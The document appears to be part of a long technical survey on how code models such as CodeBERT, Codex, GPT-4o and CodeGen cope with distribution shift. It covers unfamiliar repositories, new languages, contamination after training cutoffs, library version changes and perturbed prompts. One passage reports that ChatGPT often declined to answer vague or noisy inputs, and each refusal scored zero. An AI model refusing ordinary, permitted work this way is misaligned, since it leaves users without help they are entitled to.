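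|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 96.91% | 97.01% | 98.37% | 98.29% |
| Programmer | 96.53% | 96.47% | 98.30% | 98.53% |
| Time | 97.51% | 92.64% | 98.06% | 99.44% |
| Token frequency | 97.50% | 61.04% | 98.51% | 96.92% |
| Syntax tree | 96.98% | 71.17% | 99.52% | 87.04% |

Here, neither model's performance changed on code from new programmers. On newer submissions, the convolutional network dropped about five points, while CodeBERT did slightly better. The time split is a fairly mild test because it uses newer solutions to the same old problems, not problems published after a model's training cutoff.

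The programmer split was harder for the convolutional network in Python800-S, where its score fell from 77.2% to 66.9%. CodeBERT's score rose slightly on the same split, from 96.2% to 97.0%, so the held-out programs don't seem to be harder in themselves. The convolutional network had only 180 training programs per problem in this dataset, compared with 732 in Python75, which may have made it rely more on particular programmers' habits.

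Pre-trained models also did much better on unusual tokens. On the token split of Python800-S, CodeBERT scored 89.9% and RoBERTa 88.5%. The convolutional network scored 53.83% in the paper's tables (53.43% in its text), and a simpler network that ignores token order scored 34.5%. GraphCodeBERT's reported 97.8% is probably a copying error, since both its figures for this split are identical to CodeBERT's for the syntax-tree split.

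Hu and colleagues credit pre-training on several programming languages for this advantage. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because RoBERTa was pre-trained on English text and still came within two points of CodeBERT. Pre-training of any kind, or the larger architecture, may also help.

Despite its pre-training, CodeBERT lost points on two of the syntax-tree splits, 12.5 on Python75 and 8.8 on Java250-S, but it gained 1.6 on Python800-S. The same rule for choosing unusual programs can therefore produce a hard test on one dataset and an easy one on another.

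### How to read the gaps

On the task split, the convolutional network scored 0% on all three datasets because it can only output problems from its training set, and the test problems were held out of that set. Any classifier of this kind would score zero, so the result doesn't measure how well the network handles unfamiliar code. The task split is useful only for checking whether a system can recognise that an input doesn't belong to any known class.

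The token and syntax-tree splits also need caution, because Hu and colleagues selected the programs in them for being unlike the training set. People wrote these programs for ordinary reasons, and nobody searched for ones that a particular model would fail, so the splits fall between ordinary shift and a deliberate stress test. A team that starts using a model on new code will meet some unusual files among ordinary ones.

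How much this matters can be worked out for Java250-S, where the out-of-distribution set is exactly a fifth of the solutions. On the token split, the convolutional network scored 89.01% on the typical four fifths and 65.85% on the unusual fifth. Its accuracy over both groups in their natural proportions is

0.8 × 89.01 + 0.2 × 65.85 = 84.4%

With a random split, the same kind of network scored 84.2% and 84.4% on its two test sets. Leaving every unusual program out of the training set therefore barely lowered its overall score. The rule may have sorted the programs into easy and hard ones, in which case most of the 23-point gap is a difference in difficulty. Or training only on typical programs may have made the network better at those and worse at the others, and the two effects cancelled out.

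The same calculation for CodeBERT gives 95.4%, compared with 95.7% and 96.1% for the random split. For the convolutional network on Python800-S, it gives 74.2%, compared with about 78%. In that case the missing programs did lower the score by about four points, but this is far less than the 25-point gap between the two test sets.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of ten real-world distribution shifts, explains that comparing a model's scores on two different test sets mixes the effect of the shift with any difference in difficulty. To separate the two, researchers can keep the test set fixed and compare a model trained with examples from the new source to one trained without them. This requires a lot of labelled data from the new source, which is often unavailable. When there are many sources, it is easier to assign them at random to training and testing, so that neither side is harder on average.

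### Repositories the model has not seen

Py150, the code dataset in *WILDS*, assigns repositories to its data splits at random. It contains 150,000 Python files from 8,421 GitHub repositories, and the task is to predict the next token in a file. *WILDS* fine-tuned CodeGPT, a small pre-trained code model, on files from 5,477 repositories, then tested it on other files from those repositories and on files from 2,471 repositories not used for fine-tuning.

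| Tokens predicted | Same repositories | New repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| All tokens | 74.5% | 69.6% |

The drop is smaller over all tokens because brackets, commas and keywords are much the same in every project. Class and method names depend more on the project and its libraries, and they are mostly what developers want from code completion. The error rate for these names rose from 24.6% to 32.1%, or about 30% more mistakes. Because of the random assignment, this is better evidence that unfamiliar code lowers accuracy than the larger gaps in CodeS are.

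The benchmark's developers also tried three training methods designed to make models robust to shifts between sources. CORAL and IRM use different penalties to discourage internal representations that differ between repositories, while Group DRO concentrates on the repositories where the model's loss is highest. All three methods did worse on new repositories than ordinary training, with accuracies between 64.3% and 65.9% on class and method names.

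IRM shrank the accuracy gap between familiar and new repositories from 7.5 points to 3.0, but only because accuracy fell more on familiar repositories (from 75.4% to 67.3%) than on new ones (from 67.9% to 64.3%). A small gap is therefore a sign of a good model only if accuracy on unfamiliar code is also high.

### What examples from the new project recover

A team could also adapt a model by showing it some of the team's own code. Arakelyan, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, tested this on JavaScript functions from organisations, repositories and folders that were absent from the training data. They gave each model a few examples, either from the same source as the test functions or from other sources chosen at random. The difference in performance between the two conditions shows how much it helps to draw the examples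 from the same source.

CodeT5 (700 million parameters) was fine-tuned on the examples. Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) received them in the prompt. The table shows the results for new organisations with eight examples, or fewer where eight did not fit in the prompt.

| Model and task | No examples | Examples from elsewhere | Examples from the same organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
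| CodeT5, summarising | – | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| Codex, summarising | 1.6 | 6.7 | 20.7 |
| ChatGPT, summarising | 4.6 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| CodeT5, writing code | – | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Codex, writing code | 5.8 | 16.8 | 23.9 |

BLEU scores the summaries by how much their wording overlaps with the developer's comment. CodeBLEU, which scores the generated code, also compares its structure with that of the original. Both scores range from 0 to 100, and neither involves running the code.

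Examples from the same organisation tripled the BLEU scores of summaries by CodeT5 and Codex, but the gain may partly reflect style rather than better understanding of the code. Codex scored 1.6 with no examples, and examples from unrelated projects quadrupled that, presumably because they showed what a comment in this dataset looks like. Examples from the same organisation also show its house style, and summaries that match that style get higher BLEU scores. A correct summary with different wording can score close to zero.

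ChatGPT gained little from any examples. Arakelyan and colleagues found that it often declined to answer when the input was vague or noisy, and each refusal scored zero. These refusals partly explain its low scores, which therefore don't show that it was less sensitive to the source of the examples.

Labelled examples from the new project were not essential. For each test function, Arakelyan and colleagues retrieved the most similar functions from the training data, all from other projects, and used those as examples. With eight retrieved examples, Codex scored about 21.5 on summaries for new repositories, compared with 19.0 when the examples came from the repository itself. But the examples had to be matched to each function. When they were sampled from everything retrieved for the repository, Codex's score fell to 13.0.

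Retrieval helped CodeT5 less when the test functions came from a different dataset, although both datasets consist of code from GitHub. Arakelyan and colleagues suspect that small differences in how the datasets were collected caused this. A company's private code could easily differ from public code more than these datasets differ from each other.

### Noticing that code is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector can warn when an input is unfamiliar code that a model may not be able to handle. It gives each input a score for how familiar it looks. Detectors are usually judged by AUROC, the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher familiarity score than a random out-of-distribution one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

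Hu and colleagues tested four detectors of unfamiliar inputs on the convolutional network, all taken from other fields, mainly image recognition. The task split should be the easiest case, since its programs solve problems the network has never seen. The simplest detector, which treats low confidence in the top answer as a sign of unfamiliarity, scored 91%, 81% and 79% on the three datasets. None of the three more elaborate detectors (ODIN, Mahalanobis and Outlier Exposure) scored above 71%. ODIN scored 13% on Python800-S, so it usually rated the unfamiliar programs as more familiar than the others.

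Even the simplest detector was of little use for subtler shifts. It scored 58% on the programmer split of Python800-S, so a team relying on it would have had almost no warning that the network's accuracy had dropped by ten points.

In *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yan, Duong and colleagues (2025) designed two detectors specifically for code, which take a comment paired with a function as input. The first, COOD, trains only on ordinary pairs from GitHub and flags a pair if the comment and the code don't seem to match. The second, COOD+, also trains on a few labelled examples of each kind of unfamiliar pair, equal to 1% of the training data per kind. The table gives AUROC for Python.

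| Kind of unfamiliar pair | Best borrowed detector without labelled outliers | COOD | COOD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer from Stack Overflow | 82.6% | 86.6% | 98.8% |
| Comment from a different function | 73.2% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Comment with some words shuffled | 68.0% | 72.8% | 98.0% |
| Code with the wrong variable used somewhere | 53.9% | 49.2% | 97.9% |

Without labelled examples, none of the methods detected buggy code. Using the wrong variable may change only one token and leave a function that looks normal. COOD+ performed very well on all four kinds of shift, but it was trained on examples of the same four kinds, so the results don't show how it would handle a shift that nobody had thought to label, which is when a detector is most needed. Only the Stack Overflow pairs are natural distribution shift in the sense used here, because Yan and colleagues created the other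 three kinds artificially.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether detecting unfamiliar inputs helps with code search, in which a model finds the function that matches a description. Replacing 15% of the Python test pairs with unfamiliar ones lowered the score of a search model based on GraphCodeBERT from 69.2 to 65.9 out of 100. Filtering the pairs with COOD+ first raised the same model's score to 73.1, above the 70.2 it scored when only the truly unfamiliar pairs were removed. Yan and colleagues think the filter also discarded some poor-quality ordinary pairs. As with Bielik and Vechev's type predictor, part of the improvement comes from declining to answer hard cases.

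### Languages and libraries with little public code

The shifts so far involve popular languages, but many companies have internal languages that could not appear in public training data. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) used two new public languages, Gleam and MoonBit, as stand-ins for these in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* They translated the same function-writing problems into nine languages and ran four models ten times on each problem. Using the same problems keeps the difficulty roughly constant, as *WILDS* recommends.

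On average across three benchmarks, the models passed all the tests in 79% of attempts in Python and Java, 62% in five less common languages, and 9% in Gleam and MoonBit. The table shows results for two of the models on the hardest benchmark, along with each language's number of public GitHub repositories in July 2025.

| Language | Repositories | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77.7% | 88.9% |
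| Java | 18,700,000 | 59.3% | 86.4% |
| R | 981,000 | 55.0% | 80.1% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 65.4% | 69.1% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 53.8% | 84.0% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 52.4% | 73.2% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 32.3% | 52.1% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

How well models perform in a language depends on more than the amount of public code. Across the three benchmarks, the four models did better in Lua than in R in 11 of 12 comparisons, although Lua has about half as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from its resemblance to Python. Resemblance to other languages also explains the few successes in MoonBit, such as a function for the volume of a cube, whose one-line body would be valid in many languages.

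Syntax errors caused most failures in Gleam and MoonBit, about two thirds for GPT-4o and up to 90% for o3-mini. In the other languages except Java, they typically caused less than 10%. The models may well have been able to work out many of the solutions but not to write them in the new languages.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the training data for GPT-4o and o3-mini ended in October 2023, before either new language had a stable release. Models from 2026 could have trained on much more Gleam, so these scores don't estimate how they would do. The results are more relevant to a company's private language, which later models won't have trained on either, though a stronger model might still learn it better from material in its prompt.

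The most effective remedy was further training on the little code available, about 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. This works best on a base model, one that has not yet learned to follow instructions, because further training can damage that ability. Giagnorio and colleagues got around the problem by adding the ability back afterwards. If θ_base and θ_instruct are the weights of the two published versions of a model, and θ_lang those of the base version after further training on the new language, the final weights are

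θ_final = θ_lang + (θ_instruct − θ_base)

Further training alone raised success on the hardest benchmark from almost zero to around 15%, and adding the difference in weights raised it above 25%. This is a large gain, but it still falls just short of 27%, the lowest result for the less common languages.

Private libraries pose a similar problem within a familiar language. The model has learned the syntax, but its training data contained no code that uses the library's functions. The usual approach is to retrieve the relevant documentation and put it in the prompt. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) argues that researchers studying this approach have too rarely examined whether models can then call the functions correctly and combine them. In the experiments with Gleam and MoonBit, retrieved passages from the manual reduced syntax errors by about 9%, while five examples of working code reduced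 them by about 15%, which suggests that documentation alone is of limited help.

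## Problems and libraries newer than the training data

To test a model on unfamiliar code, researchers have to know which code it trained on. For most large language models only the developer knows this, and a repository that looks new may well have been in the training data. Researchers can use dates instead, because contest problems and library versions have publication dates and developers usually state a training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. A model can't have trained on a problem written after its cutoff, so time is the easiest natural shift to measure for these models. The time split in CodeS used newer solutions to old problems, whereas later benchmarks go by the dates of the problems themselves.

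### How LiveCodeBench uses dates

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 programming problems from contests held on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces between May 2023 and May 2024. Each problem has a contest date, a difficulty label and a set of tests, about 17 on average. The paper evaluates each model only on problems that appeared after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not published a cutoff. The model writes ten programs for each problem, and its score is the share of programs that pass all the tests. Plotting the score by contest month also shows whether it changes around the cutoff.

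Some models scored lower on newer problems. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released it. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, just after its training data ended. Codestral, a code model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. These models are now obsolete, but researchers still test models by comparing their scores on older and newer problems.

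LiveCodeBench's sixth release has 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. If a model's training data runs past that month, their dates no longer guarantee that any of these problems are new to it.

### What a drop after the cutoff could mean

A drop like this has at least three possible causes. The model may have memorised the older problems or their solutions, which is contamination. The later problems may be harder. Or they may differ in kind, for example by needing techniques that were rare before, which would be a real distribution shift. If the cause is contamination, the score on the older problems is inflated and the lower score is the better estimate of the model's ability. Otherwise, both scores may be accurate for their own periods.

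A control model can separate the first cause from the other two. Suppose that model M's training data ended between an early and a late group of problems, and control model C's ended before both. Write A_M(early) for M's accuracy on the early problems, and so on. The advantage M got from training on data from the early period is then

[A_M(early) − A_M(late)] − [A_C(early) − A_C(late)]

If M falls from 50% to 30% and C from 40% to 35%, about 15 points of M's 20-point drop are due to its training data and the other 5 to the newer problems being harder. This assumes that harder problems lower both models' scores by the same number of points, which is doubtful if one model is much stronger than the other.

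Those 15 points could still come either from test problems in the early training data or just from what that data taught the model about problems of the time. The cleanest test would be to train a second copy of M on the same data without the test problems, but most researchers can't afford that. A cheaper test is to reword the early problems so that the model no longer recognises them, while keeping the algorithm they require. If the advantage disappears, it probably came from memorised text.

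LiveCodeBench's results suggest that contamination explains the DeepSeek drop, and probably GPT-4o's. GPT-4-Turbo can serve as a control because its training data ended in April 2023, before the first problem, and its scores did not vary drastically from month to month. The drops also occurred mainly on LeetCode, while all models' scores on AtCoder stayed fairly stable. The mix of difficulty labels hardly changed either. Based on Jain and colleagues' counts, 22% of the problems from May to August 2023 were labelled "hard", compared with 25% of the later ones. A general rise in difficulty could hardly have cut one model's score from 60% to nearly zero in four months while leaving others almost unaffected. DeepSeek's developers had noticed higher scores on LeetCode contests from July and August, and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

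Overlap between the training and test periods does not always raise a model's scores, though. The training data of Anthropic's Claude 3 models ran until August 2023, but their scores didn't drop sharply on later problems.

Jain and colleagues found another sign that scores on old benchmarks can mislead. They compared models' scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems and on HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval, a 2021 set of short Python exercises. Base models and closed commercial models did about equally well on both, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-following model, for example, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Jain and colleagues suspect that these fine-tuned models had overfitted to HumanEval, perhaps because their fine-tuning data was too narrow.

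### The same problems in four languages

*Perish or Flourish?* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 LeetCode problems from 2021 to 2025, using Haskell, OCaml and Scala, which support functional programming, and Java for comparison. To look for contamination, Lang and colleagues sorted the problems into six periods and tracked GPT-4o's success rate. In Java the rate dropped from 52.0% to 32.8%, and Scala showed a similar decline, with 35.8% falling to 21.6%. They describe the rates in OCaml and Haskell as low and stable throughout.

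Using several languages provides another control, because if the later problems were harder, GPT-4o should have done worse on them in all four languages. Lang and colleagues see the drops in Java and Scala as a possible sign of contamination, and attribute the stable scores in OCaml and Haskell to the small amount of training data in those languages. LeetCode doesn't support OCaml or Haskell, so they had to build their own starter code for both. This supports their explanation, because GPT-4o could have memorised LeetCode users' solutions in Java or Scala, but few would have been available in the other two languages.

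The figures don't fit together well, and one of the labels may be wrong. GPT-4o's success rate over all the Scala problems was 38.8%, which is above both 35.8% and 21.6%. If those are the rates for the first and last periods, the rate must have risen above 38.8% in between rather than declining steadily. The overall rate in OCaml was 36.2%, only 2.6 points below Scala's.

The Java result is more dependable, because the overall rate of 43.7% lies between the two ends. It also agrees with LiveCodeBench's finding that GPT-4o did worse on newer LeetCode problems. But Lang and colleagues don't adjust for difficulty, and there is no reliable comparison to the other languages, so the Java drop could have any of the three causes.

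### Rewording the old problems

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had OpenAI's o4-mini reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024, with instructions to change the names, setting and test values but keep the algorithm and difficulty. In one example, a question about strings of round brackets becomes one about square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on original problems published after their training cutoffs, but this decline was no longer clear on the reworded versions.

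This counts against difficulty as the explanation. The reworded problems need the same algorithms, so if the later ones had been harder, they should have stayed harder after rewording. The result is what one would expect if the models had memorised the wording of the older problems, or solutions tied to that wording.

Zhang and colleagues show in a graph that the decline disappeared, but the evidence would be stronger if their text said whether scores on early problems fell or scores on later problems rose. A fall to the level of the later scores would mean the models had lost the benefit of memory. If the later scores rose instead, o4-mini may just have made those problems easier to understand. Zhang and colleagues also had o4-mini rewrite the test cases, and any mistakes there would make correct programs fail.

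Their experiments outside programming also show that results depend on the form of the question. They had o4-mini write 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers, and eight models scored 2.2 points higher on average for papers published after the models' training cutoffs. When the questions instead asked models to fill in words missing from abstracts, scores mostly fell after the cutoff. On one set of abstracts, three models lost between 3.5 and 5.3 points. The two kinds of question differ in more than wording, since the first tests reasoning in several steps and the second tests recall of a phrase.

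Zhang and colleagues suggest that the unexpected small rise after the cutoff may occur because recent papers contain more trivial results, which would make for easier questions. Newer problems can therefore be easier or harder than older ones. If they get easier while a model loses the benefit of memorisation, the two effects can cancel out and leave scores unchanged.

Another experiment tested this directly with 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public. Zhang and colleagues estimated which of 10,000 training documents most influenced the model's response to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of questions that a language model had written from the same papers. Zhang and colleagues stress that the lack of a decline doesn't rule out contamination.

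### A smooth curve for newer models

*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a time split on more recent models. Its benchmark has 322 contest problems in which the program must obtain its input through queries. In one, it must find the position of the k-th zero in a hidden list by querying the sums of chosen stretches, with a limit on the number of queries. The best models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2, solved 55.4% and 54.2% of the problems on a single attempt.

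To look for contamination, Li and colleagues averaged each model's success rate over all problems from a given year onwards, then repeated this with later and later starting years. The averages changed gradually for all six models they checked, with no sudden drops.

This method is not very sensitive, because each average also includes every later year. Suppose each year has the same number of problems, and a model solves 60% of those from each year between 2016 and 2024 but only 30% of those from 2025. The average is 57% from 2016 onwards, 55% from 2020, 50% from 2023, 45% from 2024 and 30% from 2025. The sudden halving of the success rate appears as a gradual decline until the last step, which depends on a single year's problems. The cuts also follow calendar years, not each model's training cutoff. If nearly all the problems are older than a model's cutoff, the model could have memorised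 problems from every year and still produce a smooth curve. The result does make it unlikely that one period dominates the scores, which is all Li and colleagues claim.

### When a library update changes the correct answer

Updating a library can change the correct answer to a coding request, because the new version may need different code. Renaming a variable doesn't change the correct answer, and rewording a contest problem shouldn't either. A model can therefore be robust to renaming by ignoring variable names, but it has to take the library version into account to answer correctly when versions need different code.

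*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 328 Python problems about 26 libraries. Each problem names a library version and has tests that run with that version installed. One problem asks for a function that uses version 0.13.0 of the drawing library seaborn to draw a violin plot, which shows the distribution of a set of values as a smooth outline. The function has to scale the bandwidth, which controls how smooth the outline is, to 1.5. The first line below is GPT-4o-mini's answer, and the second uses the newer interface.

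```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)
```

The parameter `bw` is deprecated in seaborn 0.13.0, meaning the library's developers advise against using it and have provided replacements, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The benchmark's test rejected the first line with the message that `bw` should not be used. A reader who doesn't know seaborn's history would see nothing wrong with the code.

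Misra and colleagues deliberately chose library versions from 2014 to 2023, which fall within the training period of most of the models they tested. In most cases the models had probably seen both the old and the new interface, so the difficulty was choosing the one that matched the version. *RustEvo^2* (2025), a Rust benchmark, describes a similar problem in which models often fall back on older ways of writing code because these were more common in their training data, even when the newer function existed before the cutoff. Training on more recent data may therefore not be enough, because the data will still contain a lot of old code.

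The table shows success rates on *GitChameleon 2.0* in three conditions. In the second, the model received three passages that a search system retrieved from the libraries' documentation. In the third, it received no documentation, but if its first program failed a short test, it received the error and could try again. The final program counted as correct if it passed a separate set of tests.

| Model | No help | Documentation | Error message and second try |
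|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 (Mistral) | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score with documentation, 59.4%. All these models date from the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in late 2026.

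Documentation raised scores by 6 to 10 points, which seems small for an open-book test. A large part of the problem was the search system, whose three retrieved passages included only about half of the relevant documents. The models often had to answer without the page they needed, so the scores don't show how well a model would do if it always had the right page.

The error messages helped more, by 11 to 19 points. Some of that gain may come from messages that give away the fix, since the one in the seaborn example names the two parameters to use instead. Some libraries do give developers hints like this, but a function that has silently changed its behaviour produces no message. Misra and colleagues also found that the second try raised success on the short tests more than on the separate ones, so some of the repairs fixed only what the model had been shown.

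Being able to look things up did not always improve results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had internet access and could run commands, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 48.8% of the problems, the same as the model alone. Goose, another coding agent, solved 55.5% with GPT-4.1, seven percentage points more than that model alone.

### Changes the model has not seen

Interfaces that changed after the cutoff pose a harder problem, because what the model learned about them is now wrong. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) collects changes from library versions released after December 2023 and gives the model the updated documentation. This tests whether the model follows the documentation when it contradicts what the model learned in training. As with LiveCodeBench, the test depends on the model's cutoff. A model trained on code from 2024 and 2025 may already know many of the changes, in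 which case the documentation no longer contradicts what it learned.

VersionExec, the benchmark in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026), works in the opposite direction: it starts from projects that use a recent version of a library and asks for code that runs on an older one. It runs each program with both versions and excludes every task whose generated solution works with both. The remaining tasks are good for comparing models, but failure rates on them exaggerate how often library versions cause trouble in everyday work, where much code runs on either version. The unusual files in CodeS present the same problem.

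Scores also depend on whether deprecated code counts as a failure. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) reports results under a lenient rule that accepts deprecated functions and a strict rule that doesn't. A system with a memory component passed 74.4% of tasks under the lenient rule and about 45% under the strict one, a drop of 29.3 points. A system that retrieved documentation dropped only 3.7 points. The sample seems to be small, since all the published percentages are multiples of 1/82. If it has 82 tasks, the first drop is 24 tasks and the second is three.

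The lenient score is the relevant one for a team that has fixed its library version and doesn't plan to update, because deprecated functions still work in that version. If a team updates regularly, the strict score is more relevant, since the team will probably have to rewrite every deprecated call.

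## Perturbed prompts and the requests developers write

LiveCodeBench and *GitChameleon 2.0* give models carefully edited instructions, whereas developers' own prompts contain typos, personal naming habits and half-finished code. In *ReCode*, Wang and colleagues test whether such small differences change the code a model writes. They start from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, and run each generated function against the exercise's tests.

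### Four families of changes

Each prompt contains a function name and a docstring, which describes in English what the function should do. *ReCode* changes prompts in four ways.

| Family | Changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | Ten, including typos, random capitals, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into German and back | "in a string" becomes "in a chain" |
| Function name | Six, including typos, synonyms and a different naming style | `find_char_long` becomes `findCharLong` |
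| Syntax | Six: three ways of renaming a variable, swapped operands, a different kind of loop, and dead code | `a<b` becomes `b>a` |
| Format | Six, including blank lines, tabs for spaces, and a docstring turned into comments | A tab replaces four spaces |

For the syntax and format families, Wang and colleagues add the first half of a correct solution to the prompt for the model to finish. They don't alter the names of functions, variables and types in the docstring, since a typo there could change which program the prompt describes.

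Even changing the naming style of a function can make a model complete it incorrectly. CodeGen-16B-mono, a 16-billion-parameter model from 2022, correctly completed a function called `remove_lowercase`, which deletes the lowercase letters from a text. When the name was changed to `removeLowercase`, the model wrote a function that converted the whole text to lower case instead.

### The robust pass rate

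Wang and colleagues choose the prompt changes at random, without using the model's output, but score the model on the worst result. For each problem and each transformation, they create s altered prompts. In the simplest case, the model answers each prompt once, and the robust pass rate is the share of problems for which all s answers pass the tests.

The general version allows n attempts per prompt. Let rc(x) be the number of attempts, out of n, that succeed on all s versions of problem x, where attempt 1 means the first answer to every version, and so on. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, then

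RPₛ@k = mean over x of [ 1 − C(n − rc(x), k) / C(n, k) ]

This is the probability that at least one of k attempts, chosen at random from the n, succeeded on every version. With n = k = 1, it reduces to the simple share.

Here is a made-up example with four problems, one transformation and s = 5.

| Problem | Original prompt | Altered prompts solved |
|---|---|---|
| A | Solved | 5 of 5 |
| B | Solved | 4 of 5 |
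| C | Solved | 0 of 5 |
| D | Failed | 1 of 5 |

The model solves 75% of the original prompts and 50% of the altered ones (10 out of 20). Its robust pass rate is 25%, because A is the only problem it solves in all five altered versions. B and C count equally as failures, although the model solves four altered versions of B and none of C.

*ReCode* has two further measures. Robust drop is the relative fall from the ordinary pass rate to the robust one, here (75 − 25) / 75, or 67%. Robust relative is the share of problems where an altered prompt changes the outcome in either direction. Here it is 75%, because B and C went from solved to failed and one altered prompt turned D from failed to solved.

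Averaging over random rewrites would give 50%. An adversarial search would use the model's responses to choose further changes, and might find a version of A that fails. The robust pass rate lies between the two because it takes the worst result from a fixed number, s, of random draws. Wang and colleagues tried values of s from 1 to 10 and recommend 5 as a compromise between the computation required and the strength of the test.

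### What the drops contain

The table shows CodeGen-16B-mono's results with s = 5. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so its answers don't vary by chance.

| Family | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, robust | MBPP, original | MBPP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
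| Syntax | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Format | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

These rates are stricter than s = 5 suggests. For a problem to count as robust to docstring changes, the model had to solve all five versions for each of the ten transformations, so a single failure in 50 prompts disqualified the problem. The other families have up to 30 prompts per problem.

Some of the altered prompts look unnatural. Five annotators rated how natural the prompts looked from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning possible but rare. The average fell from 0.92 for the originals to 0.75 for altered HumanEval prompts and 0.80 for altered MBPP prompts, mostly because of typos and random capitals. Replacing words with synonyms can also distort the meaning. One MBPP docstring asks for all words "which are at least 4 characters long in a string". The altered version asks for words "which equal at least 4 character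 long in a chain", which a programmer might well misread too.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to changes in syntax, and see this as a limit on the models' understanding of it. But the syntax family combines very different changes, and one of them may account for most of the drop. A later study, discussed below, reports each transformation separately. In it, CodeGen-6B-multi solved 55% of half-finished Java functions in their original form, 7% with dead code added, and between 31% and 37% with any one of the other five syntax changes. The dead code may mislead the model about what the function should do next.

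Larger models usually solved more of the altered problems, though not always. With docstring changes on HumanEval, CodeGen-mono's robust pass rate was 12.2% with 2 billion parameters and 10.4% with 6 billion. Larger models also did not reliably lose a smaller share of the problems they had originally solved. Between the CodeGen-mono models with 2 billion and 16 billion parameters, the average robust pass rate rose from 17.4% to 21.7%, but the average robust drop over both datasets and all four families of changes was about 50% for the smaller model and 51% for the larger. For InCoder, the same average drop fell from about 70% with 1 billion parameters to 64% with 6 billion. CodeGen-mono's robust relative rose from 27.9% to 35.9% between its smallest and largest versions, which Wang and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. Part of that rise is expected, because a model that solves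 more of the original problems has more of them to lose.

### Other languages and stricter tests

In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) extended *ReCode* to Java, C++ and JavaScript. They tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters: two sizes each of InCoder and CodeGen, plus Magicoder and Qwen2.5-Coder.

Rabbi and colleagues also made the tests much stricter. HumanEval-X, an existing multilingual version of HumanEval, has about seven tests per problem. They translated the tests from EvalPlus, a more thorough Python suite, which gave them over 700 per problem. The new tests also exposed errors in the reference solutions, and the researchers had to correct 30 to 50 of these in each language.

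All six models did worse on altered prompts in all three languages. The size of the drop depends heavily on the scoring rule. The table gives the robust drop for CodeGen-6B-multi under the stricter tests, first when the model must solve all five versions and then when three are enough.

| Family | Java, all 5 | Java, 3 of 5 | C++, all 5 | C++, 3 of 5 | JavaScript, all 5 | JavaScript, 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
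| Docstring | 65% | 19% | 56% | 19% | 61% | 27% |
| Function name | 68% | 26% | 40% | 9% | 53% | 12% |
| Syntax | 48% | 29% | 63% | 39% | 47% | 25% |
| Format | 23% | 2% | 51% | 16% | 38% | 20% |

Neither column shows how often a single typo would spoil an answer. That would be the plain average over altered prompts.

Chance may also contribute to the drops. Rabbi and colleagues describe their evaluation as greedy but give a sampling temperature of 0.2, and they note that identical prompts can produce different answers. The worst of five answers can therefore be a failure even if all five prompts are the same, which can happen with transformations such as back-translation. Running each original prompt five times would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

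The baseline scores are also low. Given only a function name and a docstring, CodeGen-6B-multi solved 12% to 14% of the 164 problems, or about 20 per language. InCoder's 1-billion-parameter version solved 2% in Java, so its drop of around 90% under docstring changes is based on three or four problems.

Rabbi and colleagues rank Java as the most robust language and C++ as the most fragile, but for CodeGen-6B-multi the ranking depends on which part of the prompt changes. C++ has the largest drops when syntax or format changes, though JavaScript is level with Java on syntax. When docstrings or function names change, C++ has the smallest drops if all five versions must pass.

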